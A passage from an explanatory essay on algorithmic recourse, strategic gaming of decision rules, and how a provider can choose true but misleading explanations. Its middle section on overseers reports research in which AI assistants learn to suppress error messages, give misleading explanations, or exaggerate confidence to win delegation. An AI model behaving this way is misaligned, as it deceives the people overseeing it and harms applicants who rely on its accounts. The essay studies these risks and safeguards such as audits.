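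The paper's experiments on real data all assume the compliant case. On census data, the error rate of one neural network rose from 16 to 38 per cent, while that of a gradient-boosted tree model fell from 15 to 5 per cent under one method of generating advice. Error rates rose much more often than they fell, both on the census data and on a set of home-equity loans. No dataset records whether a person would have been qualified after a change she never made, so the experiments used a second model's estimates.

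### Raising the bar in anticipation

A provider that expects people to act on its advice can tighten its rule beforehand, like the lender that moved its threshold from 60 to 70 because everyone could climb ten points. Fokkema and colleagues analyse a provider that can exactly cancel out the effect of recourse. In the defiant case, recourse then doesn't change the provider's lowest possible error rate. The same people get loans, but some of them first have to make a change that benefits nobody. In the compliant case the error rate can fall, because a person who climbs from 60 to 70 is a safer borrower by the time she gets her loan. But if the provider keeps its original dividing line, still nobody gets a loan who would have been refused without the advice.

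Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what this costs the people who deserved approval from the start. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost, among qualified people, of reaching a profile that the rule accepts:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; y = 1\right]$$

With the lender's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the squared-distance cost used earlier, a person who is *d* points short of the threshold has a cost of *d*²/0.58. Suppose the people who deserve loans have scores spread evenly between 60 and 80. At a threshold of 60, their burden is zero. At 70, the cost is 172 for someone who starts at 60, 43 for someone who starts at 65, and zero for those already at 70 or above, so the average burden is about 29.

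Milli and colleagues prove that the lender cannot escape this trade-off if profiles with a higher chance of repayment are harder to reach. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without it places a larger burden on qualified people. Strategic classification usually recommends the rule that is most accurate once everybody has responded, which places the largest burden on them of any rule the lender would have reason to consider. Milli and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold between these two rules. An aid agency after a disaster, for example, has to limit false claims, but the people who most need help may find it very hard to change their records.

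The burden can also fall unevenly. If every change costs one group twice as much as another, the average burdens are about 57 and 29 at a threshold of 70, though both were zero at 60. A gap can open even when costs are equal. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold widens the difference in burden between them. The scores are real, but the study assumes the cost of gaining a point. The model also treats every change as gaming, and Milli and colleagues accept that the burden might be justified if the same rule led unqualified people to improve.

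### When the provider retrains

Advice can fail even if the provider doesn't intend to raise its standards, because lenders and employers regularly retrain their models on recent data, some of which comes from people who took the advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask when advice still works after this retraining. They call recourse performatively valid if the retrained rule still approves everyone whose new features would have satisfied the original rule, however much of the training data comes from people who acted on the advice. They assume that the retrained rule is the best one for the new data and that the provider keeps requiring the same probability that an applicant is qualified.

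Their main example resembles the software company that looked at applicants' open-source contributions. Here, the company considers whether applicants have a degree, which is a cause of being qualified, and how active they are on the code-sharing site GitHub. That activity is only an effect of being qualified. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, they can install a tool that makes contributions automatically every day. Activity then stops predicting skill, so the retrained rule gives it no weight and the company rejects them again.

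König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences more than one variable, advice can become invalid for only two reasons. Either it tells people to change an effect, as here, or an effect has influenced who receives the advice or what it recommends. The second problem can arise even when the advice is to do something worthwhile, such as take a degree.

They show this with an example in which half the applicants have degrees. Every applicant also has some level of autonomy, which the company cannot see and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. All the degree-holders are active on GitHub, but among the others only the qualified ones are. The company interviews anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of being qualified:

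- Of the applicants with a degree, 55 per cent are qualified, so it interviews them.
- Of those with no degree who are active on GitHub, all are qualified, so it interviews them.
- Of those with no degree who are inactive, none are qualified, so it rejects them and advises them to take a degree.

The people it rejects all have autonomy below 0.55. Once they have degrees, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 are qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or about 18 per cent of them. On paper they look the same as every other degree-holder. If they make up a fifth of the degree-holders in the new data, the share of degree-holders who are qualified falls to

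$$0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.48$$

This is below 50 per cent, so the retrained rule rejects everyone with a degree, including people who earned theirs before the company gave any advice.

Advice to change only causes is safe if either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the hidden influences are drawn anew for each application, as a patient's mood might change from one day to the next. The second is that a person's new features reveal as much about those influences as her old ones did. This second condition fails in the example, because inactivity was a sign of low autonomy and it disappears when she takes the degree. The condition does hold for many simple relationships, such as linear ones with random noise added.

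### Advice that aims at improvement

König and colleagues recommend improvement-focused causal recourse, a method that König and other co-authors had introduced in 2023. It replaces the requirement that the rule approve the person with a requirement that she probably become qualified:

$$\min_{a} \ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad \Pr\left[\,y = +1 \text{ after } a \mid x\,\right] \ge t$$

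The provider chooses *t*, the required chance of success. Changing an effect cannot make anyone qualified, so the method never recommends it. A provider that sets *t* well above 50 per cent also avoids most of the extra errors described in Fokkema and colleagues' theorem.

König and colleagues tested improvement-focused recourse in five artificial settings and one based on real data, where the task was to predict students' first-year college grades. They compared it with ordinary counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, which allows for the way features affect one another but still aims only at approval. They then retrained each rule on a mixture of old data and data from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had acted fell by nearly 80 per cent under both standard methods. Under improvement-focused recourse, it was unchanged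 in all six settings. The experimenters had deliberately made the effects of the predicted outcome easier to change than its causes, so the standard methods recommended changing the effects. The results therefore give an idea of how badly advice can fail when gaming the rule is easier than improving, but not of how often this happens with real advice.

The remedy requires a lot of causal knowledge. One version needs a full causal model, which specifies how each feature arises from the others and from hidden influences, so that the provider can estimate what an action would do for a specific person. Another version needs only a graph of which features affect which, but it estimates an average for similar people. In the degree example, the full model gives a rejected applicant an 18 per cent chance of being qualified after a degree. The graph version gives 55 per cent, because it has to ignore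 her inactivity on GitHub, which the degree would change. If the company required a 50 per cent chance, only the graph version would recommend the degree.

A provider without such a model could remove every effect from both its rule and its advice. Doing so guarantees validity under König and colleagues' assumptions, but it may make the rule much less accurate, and the provider still has to know which features are effects.

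Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, let the provider choose the rule and the advice together. The rule is a weighted sum of features, and the provider recommends to each person the action that best balances a higher score against the burden of taking it. A causal model predicts how that action will change the person's other features and true outcome. The provider retrains the rule on these predictions, updates its advice to match, and repeats, looking for a stable rule that further retraining would not change.

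They prove that the process settles if people's responses are weak enough compared with how sharply the prediction error grows as the rule moves away from its best setting. Responses are stronger when features are easy to change and when changing one feature changes many others. If responses are too strong, each new rule may shift the data so much that the next rule has to change by just as much again.

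On partly artificial loan data with seven features, repeated full retraining quickly settled on a stable rule when responses were weak but never settled at the higher response strengths. On records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every response strength tested. On both datasets, the stable rule had a lower prediction error than a rule trained as if nobody would respond, and its advantage grew as responses became stronger.

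These results are encouraging, but the proof covers only response strengths below about 10⁻⁸, while the experiments used values as high as 15, so the theory doesn't explain why the process settled. For the Taiwanese clients, the model predicted a probability that another model had computed from the same features. Avasarala and colleagues assume the causal graph is known. They present their method as a way to reduce gaming, but they report prediction errors and which features people changed, and don't measure gaming directly.

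### When places are limited

In all of these models, the provider can approve everyone who is good enough. A university with a fixed number of places, or a lender with a fixed sum to lend, has to take the highest scorers. The score an applicant needs then depends on what the other applicants do, even if the provider never retrains.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this over 50 rounds, with 100 applicants and ten places per round. Each round, the ten highest scorers get places and leave, eight to twelve newcomers arrive, and everyone else receives advice on how to reach the lowest score that earned a place. They measured recourse reliability, which is the share who got a place among people who had reached the previous threshold by acting on the advice.

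Reliability was close to zero when at least about half of the people acted on the advice, those who acted followed it exactly, and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. The first round leaves 90 people without a place. If 45 of them reach the old threshold and compete for ten places, at most 22 per cent can succeed, and any newcomer with a higher score reduces that further. Reliability varied a lot when people could overshoot or fall short of the advice. In some runs with few newcomers, the threshold fell over time, which made the advice reliable but meant people had done more than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that providers measure reliability and tell applicants how uncertain the advice is.

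Another option is to give people a higher target. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed simulation in which people may give up, fail to make a change, or wait several rounds before reapplying. Advice to reach the last threshold had a reliability of about 0.4. They trained a system by trial and error to choose targets that would still be high enough when people came back. It could raise reliability to around 0.95, but fewer people carried out the advice. The targets became harder the longer the advice had to remain good.

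Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, found that advice to reach the old threshold barely improved people's chances compared with no advice. In this model, the people who were accepted the first time compete again. They fill every place and score above the old threshold, so anyone who only reaches it ranks just behind them. Higher targets work but require larger changes. On income records from California, with places for 40 per cent of applicants, Jabbari's algorithm got 9.6 per cent of the rejected people accepted when they could make only small changes, and 51.4 per cent when they could make changes up to six times as large. With the larger changes allowed, a single target for everyone did about as well as the algorithm's personal targets and required little more than half as much change on average.

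The 51.4 per cent looks less impressive once the other applicants are counted, because Jabbari's measure of success covers only those who were rejected at first. Out of every 100 people, 60 were rejected at first, and about 31 of them now have places. There are still only 40 places, so about 31 of the 40 people originally accepted have lost theirs. The exchange may still be worthwhile if the newcomers have become better qualified, as the model assumes, but if they were gaming the system, it would replace better applicants with worse ones.

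The advice also helped some groups more than others. On a US census dataset, Jabbari's algorithm gave advice to 84 per cent of the men and 67 per cent of the women who were rejected but could have reached the old threshold. It raised rejected men's chances of acceptance by about 23 percentage points and rejected women's by about 11. The algorithm was not required to treat the groups equally.

With several providers, some of this competition is avoidable. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) models many applicants who each choose the provider they could satisfy most easily. Too many choose the same one, so advice that was best for each person separately stops working. In the paper's experiments, small changes to the providers' capacities brought total welfare close to the best a central planner could achieve.

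## How a misleading explanation changes an overseer's choice: a decision model

The manager who checks the bank's AI system reads explanations to decide whether to leave it alone or intervene. Intervening takes time and money, but a faulty system left in use may cost the bank and its customers far more. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, he should intervene whenever

$$\Pr(\text{fault} \mid \text{explanation}) \times L > C$$

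where *L* is the loss from a fault that nobody corrects and *C* is the cost of intervening. An explanation can change his choice only by changing the probability he gives to a fault.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 10 per cent of systems are faulty, an uncorrected fault costs 100, and an intervention costs 5 and always works. The manager should intervene whenever the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent. Without an explanation, he estimates the chance at 10 per cent, so he intervenes every time, at a cost of 5 per system.

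Now suppose that every system comes with an explanation that either reassures or worries him. Sound systems give a reassuring one 95 per cent of the time, and faulty systems do so 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fault after a reassuring explanation is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 2.3\%$$

so he leaves those systems alone. After a worrying explanation the chance is 64 per cent, and he intervenes. In every 100 systems he misses 2 faults, which cost 200, and makes 12.5 interventions, which cost 62.5. That is about 2.6 per system, roughly half of what he paid without explanations.

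If explanations from faulty systems reassure him 80 per cent of the time and he still believes the figure is 20, he misses 8 faults in every 100 systems. His average loss is then about 8.3 per system, which is more than it would be with no explanations. If he knows that the figure is 80, a reassuring explanation lowers his estimate of the chance of a fault only to 8.6 per cent, so he intervenes regardless and his loss is 5, the same as with no explanations.

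| Cost per system | Faulty systems reassure him 20% of the time | Faulty systems reassure him 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| He believes 20% | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| He believes 80% | 5 | 5 |

The harm comes from misjudging how reliable the explanations are, but a misjudgement matters only if it changes the manager's choice. With these numbers, a reassuring explanation is worth acting on if faulty systems produce one less than 45 per cent of the time. A manager who believes this rate is 20 per cent when it is actually 40 therefore makes the same choices as a well-informed one. The limit falls quickly as the cost of an uncorrected fault rises, and would be about 4 per cent if that cost were 1,000.

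In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing explanations by how much they improve a decision. They prove that a perfect reasoner who already has all the information that went into an explanation gains nothing from it. Explanations can still help real overseers, who can't work out everything the raw information implies.

The 95 and 20 per cent figures depend on the reader as well as the explanation, because even a faithful trace is little use to an overseer who can't tell good reasoning from bad. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three language models grade another model's analyses of security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning trace and a reference answer. It graded 42 per cent of the analyses correctly, while always giving the most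 common grade would have scored 53 per cent.

### How interventions go wrong

In the bad case, missed faults account for 8 of the manager's total loss of 8.3. These are faults where he fails to intervene, for example because the explanation leaves out the system's use of postcode.

He may also try to fix the wrong cause. The explanation might reveal that something is wrong but attribute it to out-of-date income records, when the actual cause is postcode. He pays to update the records and thinks he has fixed the fault, but it remains. In the case where he judges the explanations correctly, suppose this happens with a quarter of the faulty systems that worry him. His cost per system then rises from 2.6 to 4.6, which removes most of the benefit of having explanations.

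A needless intervention, meaning one on a sound system, costs only 5 here, but these costs can add up because most systems are sound. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that fuller explanations can make needless interventions more common when the overseers are themselves language models. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, half of them wrong, and could always see the evidence against the wrong ones. When each recommendation came with a detailed account of the checks supposedly made, the models rejected 60 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 39 per cent without one. The share of wrong recommendations they missed fell only from 1.4 per cent to zero. Three of the models accounted for most of the change, and two Claude models barely reacted.

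Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth having only if a missed error causes about fifteen times as much loss as a false alarm. This assumes that half of the recommendations are wrong. If only 10 per cent were wrong, as with the manager's systems, the ratio would have to be 135. In his example it is 19, because missing a fault causes a loss 95 greater than catching it, and a needless intervention causes a loss of 5. The evidence in the experiment was always visible, so the results don't show how detailed accounts affect the detection of hidden faults.

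### When approval rewards the convincing explanation

Interventions can also go wrong over time, because overseers' approvals help decide which systems stay in use and how developers train the next ones. If overseers approve systems with convincing explanations whether or not those systems are sound, the systems that remain will tend to be the ones with convincing explanations.

Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 systems, 100 of them faulty. Half of the faulty systems give him a reassuring explanation 20 per cent of the time, and the other half do so 80 per cent of the time. He withdraws every system whose explanation worries him, then reviews the rest again with fresh explanations. After two rounds, 34 faulty systems remain, 32 of them from the more convincing half. The reviews have cut the share of faulty systems from 10 to 4 per cent. But the chance that a remaining faulty system will reassure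 him next time has risen from 50 to 76 per cent, although nobody has tried to deceive him.

Selection of this kind can only keep explanations that already exist, whereas training on approvals can create new ones. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while a person sees only a log. If an installation fails and the log is silent, the person may suppose that the assistant never attempted it, which looks better than a visible failure. Training on that person's preferences therefore teaches the assistant to suppress error messages.

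Write *G(s)* for the true value of what the assistant did, *o(s)* for what the person saw of it, and *B* for the person's beliefs about what happened. Training on approvals maximises the average of

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\left[\,G(s')\,\right]$$

which is how good the behaviour looks, instead of *G(s)*. Lang and colleagues compare behaviour that is best only by appearances with behaviour that is truly best but looks worse. If the same behaviour always produces the same observations, they prove, the first kind must have at least one of two defects. Either people overestimate it more, or it sacrifices real value so that people underestimate it less, as when an assistant fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. The problem disappears if the person knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly, much as the manager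 comes to no harm if he knows the figure is 80.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, measured this incentive in a small language model. They instructed the model not to rely on stereotypes when choosing a male or female pronoun for sentences that mentioned a profession. A reward model, which stands in for human judges during training, scored the text of each response but had no access to what had driven the answer. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses, instead of taking a single response, increased the effect of naming the profession on the rate of stereotypical answers from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. The share of explanations that acknowledged the profession's influence rose much less, from 23 to 30 per cent. Misleading explanations became less common when the reward model's input also included whether removing the profession changed the answer.

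Rewarding persuasion directly has a similar result. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour increased substantially when training rewarded a model only for how far it shifted beliefs, because the reward did not depend on how the model shifted them.

### What a rational overseer can and cannot correct

A manager who knows how often faulty systems reassure him can always ignore the explanations, so on average they can't make him worse off. He still can't recover information that they don't contain. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how much a sender with different aims can gain from this. (Harris and colleagues later applied their model to loan advice.)

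In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both initially believe there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report its result honestly. His best choice is one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, knowing that half of those she convicts are innocent. She is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone.

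A provider that wants as few interventions as possible could treat the manager in the same way. It would have all sound systems and 47 per cent of faulty ones give reassuring explanations. The chance of a fault after a reassuring explanation would then be 5 per cent, and the manager would have no reason to prefer intervening. If he leaves those systems alone, he intervenes on about 5 per cent of systems instead of all of them, and he still pays an average of 5 per system.

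This result requires the provider to commit to a policy that the manager knows. If the provider can instead say anything without penalty after seeing how a system performs, economists call its explanation cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Closer interests allow more informative communication, but a sender who always wants the same action may convey nothing (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). A provider that wants approval for every system is in that position, so a rational manager would disregard its explanations.

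The overseer can do better if the provider can withhold evidence but not falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts this case with cheap talk. If the overseer knows that a reliable system would have test results to show, he can treat their absence as a warning.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, estimated how much of the damage a well-informed receiver could undo. In their model, an AI agent reports its confidence in a task and earns a fee if the user delegates the task to it. Honest reporting is unstable because a user who expected honesty would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without penalty. The researchers gave a language model the agent's role and the true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks where that chance was low.

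This behaviour would destroy 68 per cent of the possible gains from delegation for a user who took the reports at face value. A user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated would recover 29 per cent of that loss, because the other 71 per cent came from information the reports no longer contained. The calculations used formulas instead of real users, so the figures describe the limits of good reasoning, not how people behave.

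Judging many things at once gives a receiver only limited protection. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models an AI that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions and wants a person to guess "yes" as often as possible, while she wants to guess correctly. If the answers are statistically independent, an AI that pursues its aim optimally leaves her no more accurate than if it had told her nothing. If they are related, she may gain, but her expected number of correct guesses rises by at most half. Several advisers with different biases may help her more. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina and colleagues, 2025) shows that competition between such advisers can protect a person whose interests are roughly a weighted average of theirs. An overseer who gets explanations only from the provider does not have this protection.

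### The overseer compared with the applicant

The manager's standard for approval corresponds to the decision rule in strategic classification, and the system or its provider may adapt to it. The adaptation can likewise be improvement or gaming. A developer improves the system by stopping it from using postcode, but games the review by removing postcode only from the explanation. Rewriting an explanation is usually much easier than repairing a system.

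Applicants in those models understand the rule and want the loan, but selection or a reward for convincing text can produce misleading explanations without any such motive. Arghal and colleagues likewise point out that training on human feedback can induce a motive to exaggerate that nobody designed. The manager therefore can't dismiss the problem just because he is satisfied that the provider is honest.

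A lender also learns which of its approved borrowers repay, but a manager who approves a faulty system often never learns the outcome. This difference matters for real overseers. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people learned to distrust a consistently wrong AI adviser only when they were shown the correct answers.

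The outcomes the manager does see can mislead him further. When faulty systems give him reassuring explanations 80 per cent of the time, only 31 per cent of his interventions uncover a fault, not the 64 per cent he expects. He may conclude that the explanations are too alarming and trust the reassuring ones even more. To find his mistake, he would have to inspect some of the systems that gave reassuring explanations. On average, 100 such inspections would uncover about two faults if his belief were right and about nine if the true figure were 80 per cent.

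## One decision, many valid explanations: tests of how far a provider can choose

Most decisions have several true explanations, and the provider chooses which one a manager reads. A provider that wants to keep the manager from intervening therefore does not have to lie.

Suppose the invented bank's rule also takes 10 points off anyone who lives in certain postcodes, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. An applicant from one of these postcodes earns £42,000 and has been in her job for six years. She scores 42 + 18 − 10 = 50, and the bank refuses her. It could truthfully tell her either of two things:

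- "If your income had been £52,000, we would have offered you the loan."
- "If you had lived in a different postcode, we would have offered you the loan."

If the letter mentions income, the applicant will probably look for better-paid work, whereas if it mentions postcode, she can complain of discrimination. The manager would stop the system if he knew about the postcode penalty, but an explanation that mentions only income gives him no reason to. If the bank can always find a true explanation that leaves out postcode, he will be reassured by every explanation he reads, even though the system is faulty.

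### How explanations multiply

Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that one decision could have many counterfactuals, and suggested that several varied ones might help a person more than the single closest one. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual in the German Credit dataset, which describes people by 20 features.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) compared ten counterfactual methods on one rejected applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One method found no explanation, and the others varied widely. One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A provider could include any feature in this applicant's explanation by switching methods.

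Attribution methods disagree because nobody can calculate how much a feature contributed without first deciding what to compare the person with and what counts as a contribution. LIME looks at how the score changes close to her own case. SHAP, another popular method, compares her with a reference group and divides the difference in score among her features. The choice of group decided earlier whether income or length of employment came first, and it can also hide a feature altogether. For the applicant on 50 points, two comparisons give these attributions:

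| Compared with applicants who only just pass | Income | Years in job | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other postcodes (£42,000, six years) | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| From her own postcode (£49,000, seven years) | −7 | −3 | 0 |

Each row accounts for the 10 points she is missing, but the postcode penalty disappears when the bank compares her with her neighbours. Bordt and colleagues built a similar toy example with two population groups, in which changing the reference group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

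They also used four attribution methods to explain one model's income prediction for one person in US census data. SHAP gave a lot of weight to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to capital gains. The available explanations also depend on the choice of model. On the German Credit dataset, two models were almost equally accurate, yet for a typical person fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other.

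### When the provider and the reader want different things

Bordt and colleagues' case against after-the-fact explanations rests on this freedom of choice. They argue that there is generally no unique true reason for a complicated model's decision, even for an expert who can inspect everything inside the model. People may nonetheless expect an explanation to be true, as they expect a witness's testimony in court to be. Tests can rule out unreasonable methods, such as those whose results barely depend on the model, but they can't show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

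A provider's freedom to choose among valid explanations does little harm in cooperative settings. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector wants doctors to use it well, so it will look for the explanations that help them most. But if a bank picks the explanation that is hardest to contest, an outsider has no standard for proving it chose wrongly. Concern for its reputation may not restrain the bank either, since it may never deal with a refused customer again.

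The claim that no true reason exists applies better to attributions than to counterfactuals. There is a definite answer to whether the applicant would have got the loan at a different address, and anyone who can query the system can find it. Counterfactuals are a problem because the bank chooses which true ones to tell her.

Goethals and colleagues list three motives for choosing explanations selectively: to avoid liability, to promote the provider's own beliefs, and to make more money. Without changing the model, a provider can switch explanation methods, adjust a method's settings, or rerun a method that has a random element until it likes the result. Selection can also happen without a bad motive. According to research that Goethals and colleagues cite, most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report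 in their survey of the field, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that some researchers have shown a developer can deliberately build a system whose explanations conceal discrimination.

### What an outside auditor can detect

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked whether an auditor could catch a provider choosing selectively. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the models the provider considered, $\mathcal{A}$ for the explanation methods it considered, and $A_f(x)$ for the explanation that method $A$ gives of model $f$'s decision about person $x$. The explanations it could have given her are

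$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{\,A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\; A \in \mathcal{A}\,\}$$

The provider ranks the valid explanations by some measure of quality, such as how few features they change, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the one ranked first, even if it is true.

To apply this definition, an auditor needs the ranking that the provider really used, but sees only the one it declares. In the paper's example, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. The lender finds five counterfactuals, of which these two matter most:

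| What would have had to be different | Features changed | Distance from her record |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, gender male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that ranks possible explanations by how few changes they require should report that gender mattered. A lender that wants to hide this can look at the possible explanations first and then declare that it ranks them by distance, which is also a standard measure. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

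A test of detection used US census records and DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. An imaginary provider ran DiCE ten times for each person and favoured results that left out sex, relationship and marital status. The auditor had full access, including the provider's code. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor reran the code and found that some were not the closest. When the provider claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies among the first ten people and only 8 among the first 100.

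The number of changes is a poor check on a provider's choice of explanation because so many explanations change the same number of features. The invented bank's two counterfactuals change one feature each, so a bank that promised to send the counterfactual with the fewest changes could send either.

An auditor with partial access may not know the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and so can't reproduce the provider's results exactly. The auditor could instead check the explanations' average quality for signs of selection. Hinns and colleagues compared searches that could change any feature with searches that could not change sensitive ones, using many seeds and the same 500 people each time. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so the explanations that hid the sensitive features looked better by this measure.

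Cherry-picking is almost impossible to detect from the explanations alone, even if rejected applicants pool their letters or journalists collect them. Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can detect it this way if the provider could have used any model, method and ranking. Detection becomes easier if the provider has committed itself to a simple kind of model. Suppose the provider tells women that a higher income would have won them the loan, and tells men that a lower income would have. No rule that just adds up weighted income and gender could produce both results, so the provider must have misdescribed something.

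The experiments used one dataset, one type of model and mainly one version of DiCE, which stops at the first workable answer it finds. A search that reliably found the best answer would leave less random variation for a dishonest provider to disguise its choices with, but the provider could still choose between methods and rankings.

### Advice chosen because people can act on it

A provider can also mislead people by choosing explanations for a reason that sounds helpful. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, in *Explanation Hacking* (2024), argue that the trend towards feasible, actionable explanations has ethical downsides. The bank can send the applicant with 50 points the counterfactual about income because she can change her income. The letter then implies that she was refused because of her earnings and that she is the one who needs to act. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should aim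 at understanding instead.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), which favours actionable explanations, gives the example of a person in a public lending dataset whom a model refused credit. The four features with the highest SHAP scores included age and the share of available credit in use, but changing any one of the four alone would not have altered the decision. The paper's own method named monthly income and having multiple credit lines, and changing either could have altered it. The second list is better advice, but the method always leaves out age because nobody can change their age.

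Their method scores each feature by the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. One invented applicant is 24 and has three loans and no guarantor. The rule would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because no permitted change to it would get her approved.

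Explanations that report only the features that counted most can be useless to the people who receive them. In a home-equity credit dataset, 41 per cent of the applicants a simple model refused could have won approval by changing one feature, 37 per cent needed to change at least two, and 22 per cent had no way to win approval. A list of separate features could therefore have shown at most 41 per cent a change that would work by itself. Lists of the top four SHAP features did so for 23 per cent, and LIME lists for 7 per cent.

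One reply to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh is that recourse is a recommendation, so advising an applicant to raise her income does not have to explain why the bank refused her. Huang and Grote (2026) take this view in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. The reply is convincing if the bank labels the advice as advice and gives its reasons separately. It does not justify a letter that presents the same advice as the reason for the refusal.

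Huang and Grote also doubt that understanding the main reason for a decision is enough for someone who wants to contest it. Suppose the postcode penalty were only 2 points, but it left an applicant on 59 and she would have got the loan at a different address. Her low income might have counted against her far more, so an honest account of the main reason would name income. Huang and Grote argue that a fact like the one about her address should be enough to challenge a decision, whatever the main reason was. Applicants usually can't change the features that give them grounds for a challenge, such as race, sex or age, so one counterfactual can rarely both support a challenge and show an applicant what to change.

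### Safeguards and what they cost

Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. If the bank instead shows her the whole record and asks her to check it, she can find any error in it. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help when the record is right and the rule is unfair.

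To limit cherry-picking, a provider can disclose its selection rule before it generates any explanations. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the model, the method, the ranking, the random seeds and the amount of computation. They also recommend common standards for each industry so that providers can't pick a convenient ranking. An auditor can then check that the explanations follow the declared procedure, but not whether the provider tried other procedures first without disclosing them. A fixed rule also gives some people poor advice. For example, it may tell an applicant to raise their income when they can't easily find better-paid work.

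A disclosed rule for choosing explanations can still be a bad one. A bank could openly commit to mentioning only features that people can change, follow that rule without cherry-picking, and never mention sex or race. A regulator could require the bank to report what happens when only the sensitive features change. But discrimination may appear only when several of them change together. As Huang and Grote point out, a model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With *k* yes-or-no features there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten. Testing the recorded race would also miss a model that uses postcode as a substitute for race.

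An auditor with access to the system can investigate such a rule directly, by changing the postcode on test applications or comparing approval rates between groups, without proving that anyone cherry-picked an explanation. Full access to the code and training data allows stronger tests, but Bordt and colleagues warn that these may take more staff and money than an examiner has when a large team built the system.

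Huang and Grote would let affected people test their own guesses about a decision with a limited number of queries. The provider would then no longer choose the explanation, and applicants could use facts that only they know. Their example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down after personality tests. He could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview, but only if he had suspected that the test mattered. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers help people choose their questions, which is expensive. Queries can also expose private data and trade secrets, and make the system easier to game. A strict limit on queries reduces these risks but lowers the chance that an applicant finds the evidence she needs.

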